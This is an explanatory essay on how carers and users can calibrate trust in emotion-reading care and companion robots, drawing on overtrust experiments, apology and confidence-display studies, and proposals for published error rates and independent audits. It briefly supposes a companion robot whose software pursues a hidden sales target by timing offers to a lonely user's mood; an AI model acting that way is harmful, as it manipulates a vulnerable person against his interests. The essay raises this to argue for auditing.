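| Response to every alert | If 80% were right, as she believes | With 30% right, as is the case |
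| --- | --- | --- |
| Play the recording | 108 − 27 = 81 | 40 − 95 = −55 |
| Look in first | 108 − 34 = 74 | 40 − 34 = 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The carer believes the leaflet, so she sensibly chooses the recording, and does more harm than if she had ignored the robot. If *p* is the share of alerts that are right, the recording is worth 2*p* − 1 per alert and looking in is worth *p* − 0.25. The recording is best when *p* is above 75%, looking in is best between 25% and 75%, and ignoring the robot is best below 25%. Giving the outcomes different values would move these thresholds. The carer does not need an exact figure for *p*, only the range it falls in.

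She also needs what Lee and See call resolution, which is how closely her trust matches differences in the robot's ability. For a resident in crisis who is distressed in 30% of checks, about 77% of the same robot's alerts are right. A carer who assumes that about half of all alerts are right would be close on average but wrong about both residents.

Trust also has to be specific. Functional specificity means trusting some of the robot's functions more than others, such as its alerts for loud crying more than its list of "content" residents. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust from moment to moment, for instance when someone turns on a television in the lounge.

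A robot that stays silent when it detects no distress can usually be right without giving carers a reason to end their rounds. For example, if a resident is distressed in 5% of 1,000 checks, the robot might stay silent 865 times and be right in 855 of them, or about 99%. A carer who is 99% confident in the robot's silence would then be well calibrated. But the robot would still miss ten cases of distress, a fifth of the total.

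The carer could check the leaflet's figure by looking in after ten alerts and counting how many were right. If the true share is 30%, the chance that eight or more of the ten will be right is about one in 600, so she would almost certainly notice the discrepancy. This count would not include distress that the robot missed, so somebody also has to look in on residents when there has been no alert.

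A generally suspicious carer would not necessarily be better at spotting a robot's failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation spotted 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

### People who follow faulty robots

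The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots used a fake fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and with several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

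In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' doubts about what this meant. The students may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought that the experiment required it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. A nurse who gets an alert every four minutes is also short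 of time, and her employer has told her to go by the robot's list, so she has more reason to follow it than the students had to follow their robot.

People may also go along with a robot they say they do not trust. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants meet a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice onto a plant. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to much affect whether they did as it asked. The nature of the request mattered more, for example whether they could undo its effects.

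Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and the two can differ. Nurses in a care home may say they are sceptical of the robot but follow its alerts all night, so the home would learn more by watching what they do than by asking whether they trust it.

### What an expressive robot gains and loses

Robots that read emotions usually display them too, and a display can change how much people trust a robot without changing its accuracy. Two recent experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether displays raise or lower trust.

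Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, measured brain activity, the hormone oxytocin, reported trust and actual decisions in the same sessions. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper, while a hidden operator controlled its speech from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" with half of the men, and stayed still while speaking the same script to the others.

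In each of three rounds, the men chose the most useful item for a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper then argued against their choices, and the researchers counted how often the men changed their minds. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust in both versions dropped sharply.

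It is less certain that the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell faster and further. But in their own summary of the study, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors reduced Pepper's influence and people's trust in it, whether or not it was expressive. They say expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. With the expressive Pepper, men whose oxytocin was higher during the errors trusted it less and followed its advice less often. The researchers call part of this analysis exploratory, and all the participants were men. The firmer result is that an expressive manner did not prevent Pepper from losing trust and influence when it gave bad advice.

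In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search for cubes that held the key to a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which was either good or bad at finding the right cubes and either attentive or not. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube and hung its head when she didn't. Each student then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog's recommended answers, five of which were wrong. The researchers had warned all the students that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes.

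Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent dog. Those whose dog was neither competent nor attentive followed fewer. The statistical evidence for this difference in behaviour is modest (*p* = 0.035 for the interaction), but the evidence for a difference in the trust students reported on a questionnaire is much stronger (*p* < 0.001). In interviews, 68% of students with the incompetent but attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose dog was neither. One student with the attentive dog said that it was "like me, I also do not get it right all the time".

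The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. Pepper was rude and illogical, and a warm manner makes that behaviour more jarring. The dog failed at a hard task while appearing to try its best, and students sympathised. A care robot's failure to notice a resident's pain is more like the dog's error, so families may forgive it too readily.

Based on their finding, Manor and colleagues suggest giving a warehouse robot arm cheerful gestures so that workers keep trusting it despite occasional errors. This makes sense if workers would otherwise abandon a useful machine. But the gestures would work equally well for a machine they should stop using, and falling trust would no longer warn them about it.

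Having a body also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version or a smart speaker. In one of them, however, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after a failure. In healthcare, people have followed instructions from robots more than those from tablets.

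Hidden operators controlled the fire guide, Pepper and the dog. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) points out that researchers have rarely studied how trust forms when a robot runs entirely on its own. None of the three robots told people how they felt.

The closest evidence on users' trust comes from software. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker asked 12 people to write about emotional events while a gauge called the E-meter supposedly rated how positive their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random. The median rating for its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. One participant excused it by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with". Twelve people are too few to generalise from, but they were judging the machine on the subject they knew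 best, their own feelings. In a survey of 188 people, *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), many respondents expected automatic emotion trackers to measure their emotions objectively.

### Apologies and promises

A robot can try to regain trust after an error. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched bricks for them and counted the bricks in a store. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

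Most of the recovery came from questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly. A well-calibrated person should respond in roughly this way, because the robot's sad face is no evidence that its next count will be right.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways to repair trust, and that specific explanations work better than generic ones. Promises are riskier, because when a robot promised to do better and failed again, trust fell further than when it had said nothing.

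*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as failures accumulate. In work that *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes, Esterwood and Robert found that no strategy brought trust back to its level before the first failure. On the ward with 114 false alarms a night, apologies would no longer restore trust by the first morning. This is good for users, because a robot that keeps failing can't keep their trust indefinitely by apologizing.

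An explanation helps people calibrate their trust if it lets them predict the next error. If a robot says "I mistook laughter for crying, and I often do", the nurse knows when to doubt its next alert. A promise to improve is honest only if somebody has changed the software. After Mrs Keller's fall, the robot could not have apologised, because it had no record of an error.

### Stating confidence

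*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) says that attempts to calibrate people's trust in AI usually give them information, make them think harder or train them, and that these attempts may not succeed. The simplest kind of information is a confidence figure with each reading.

The figure has to match how often the robot is right, but one that is accurate in the laboratory can be badly wrong in a care home. The maker of Mrs Keller's robot could honestly report the 89% from a balanced test set, although only 30% of the alerts in her room are right. To correct the figure, the home has to supply the share of checks at which each resident is actually distressed.

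Even on test data, the confidence scores of emotion software do not always match its accuracy. *UEmo-D1* (2026), which presents an emotion recognition model, reports that the model's confidence matched its accuracy well on some datasets but was too high across much of the range on others.

A correct confidence figure affects people's trust, but perhaps not their decisions. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports that 100 people who saw a visual display of two models' uncertainty trusted the more uncertain one less, as the researchers intended. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an earlier test in which confidence scores helped calibrate trust but were not enough to improve the decisions people and software made together. In another test it cites, the confidence level hardly affected trust, while the model's stated overall accuracy and the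 accuracy people observed mattered more.

Confidence figures can also push trust too low. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes an experiment in which self-driving vehicles communicated to pedestrians their certainty of having detected them. Twelve participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, but eight said they would trust it less, and low percentages made people question the vehicle's actions. A car should stop even for a small chance of a pedestrian, so a figure such as 20% can undermine trust in a safe decision.

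The same could happen with "30% likely to be distressed". That is six times Mrs Keller's usual rate and, under the assumptions above, justifies looking in, but the percentage alone sounds like a reason not to go. The message should therefore also give the comparison with her usual rate.

### Asking and showing

A robot that asks "Are you all right?" claims less than one that announces "You are sad", and leaves the judgement to the person. The closest tests of this approach involve decision software that makes people commit to an answer, or wait, before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such methods reduced overreliance on the software more than simple explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a maker guided by customer satisfaction may drop the most effective designs.

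The E-meter results suggest that the order matters for emotions too. If the robot shows its reading first, the person may defer to it or make excuses for it, so her answer is no longer an independent check. Springer and colleagues also cite evidence that false feedback about stress can change how stressful a difficult task feels. A robot that wrongly tells Mr Brandt that he sounds low could make him feel low. Asking is not entirely neutral either, since a question repeated every evening suggests that something is wrong.

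A robot can also show what it sensed. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested this with a working version of the E-meter, which predicted mood from the words people typed. They trained it on 6,249 diary entries by 164 people, and its average error was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One version showed only the overall rating. The other also coloured each word green, orange or red to show how the software interpreted it.

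Seeing the colours made some people think the E-meter was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. The colours helped people who had no idea how the system worked, but people who already had a theory of how it worked tended to fix on the flaws and lose confidence. Because the system errs by 16 points on average, some loss of confidence may have been an improvement, so lower trust is not always undertrust.

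An experienced nurse probably has her own idea of what distress looks like. If an alert says "loud voice and crying sounds", as in Bryant and Howard's visible-cue design, she can immediately see when the reason for it is weak. But seeing the cues might also lead her to dismiss the robot after a few silly errors, even though it detects crying on the far side of the building that she could never hear. Showing the evidence also reduces privacy somewhat, because a phone that plays a clip of Mrs Keller crying reveals more than one that shows a score.

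### Publishing error rates and checking them

A robot's stated accuracy seems to influence people more than a confidence score on each reading, so publishing its error rate could help a lot. It could also mislead people, as the leaflet's 80% did. Two counts would be harder to misread: "Of 100 alerts in homes like yours, 30 were right" and "Of 100 times that residents were distressed, the robot missed 20." A home would still need a separate count of misses for quiet distress, which is where the robot failed Mrs Keller.

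The home can then check whether staff have understood the figures. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment with software that classifies skin lesions. The researchers varied what people learned beforehand about the model's limits, then compared their estimates of its quality with its actual performance on the 15 cases each person saw. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates, whether high or low. A care home could similarly ask nurses each month what share of alerts they think were right and compare their answers with a tally of correct alerts.

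Mr Brandt cannot learn from error rates whether the robot acts in his interest or keeps what he tells it private. He can notice when it misreads him, because he knows how he feels, but he cannot see a sales target in the software or a stranger accessing the database. Eiliko's owners could have used the charm for years without learning from experience that their conversations were exposed, so someone with access to the system has to check for them.

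Springer and colleagues call for a regulatory third party to audit algorithms that make important decisions, much as official inspectors check weights and measures. Lee and See note that people already trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

To check a companion robot's purpose, an auditor would examine the goal set in its software and compare the times of its offers with the user's mood scores. To check confidentiality, the auditor would try to gain access to its data, as Sammy Azdoufal did with Eiliko. The audit would have to be repeated, because a software update can change the goal or expose the database.

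An audit can lead people to trust a robot too much. A family might see a seal for good data security and assume that the distress alerts are reliable, although the auditor never tested them. The seal should therefore show which of the three questions the audit covered. An auditor who works for the maker may also be reluctant to fail its robot, so the seal is more credible if somebody else chooses the auditor.

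### A plainer robot

Makers could also make the robot less human-like. In the robot dog experiment, students trusted a competent dog's abilities about equally whether or not it was attentive. Attentiveness made a difference only when the dog was incompetent, keeping trust higher than its performance justified. Students' trust therefore matched the dog's abilities better when it was aloof, although 30% of those who worked with an aloof, incompetent dog still trusted it, one of them because "it is very technological".

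A plain design has other drawbacks. Students felt less of an emotional bond with the inattentive dogs, rating this kind of trust 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 for the attentive ones. With the incompetent aloof dog, 85% felt no real collaboration. The men who met the motionless Pepper were also less engaged. A companion that nobody enjoys talking to won't help a lonely person, and people may ignore its good advice as well as its bad advice.

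A care home can avoid much of this conflict because the resident enjoys the robot's warm manner, while a nurse acts on its readings. The robot can nod, hum and look sympathetic with the resident, and send the nurse's phone a plain message without a face, an apology or cheerful colours.

Mr Brandt has no nurse, so he has to judge for himself whether to trust a robot that charms him, and he usually does so late in the evening. It would help if he did this in the morning with his sister, with the robot switched off and the latest audit report to hand.
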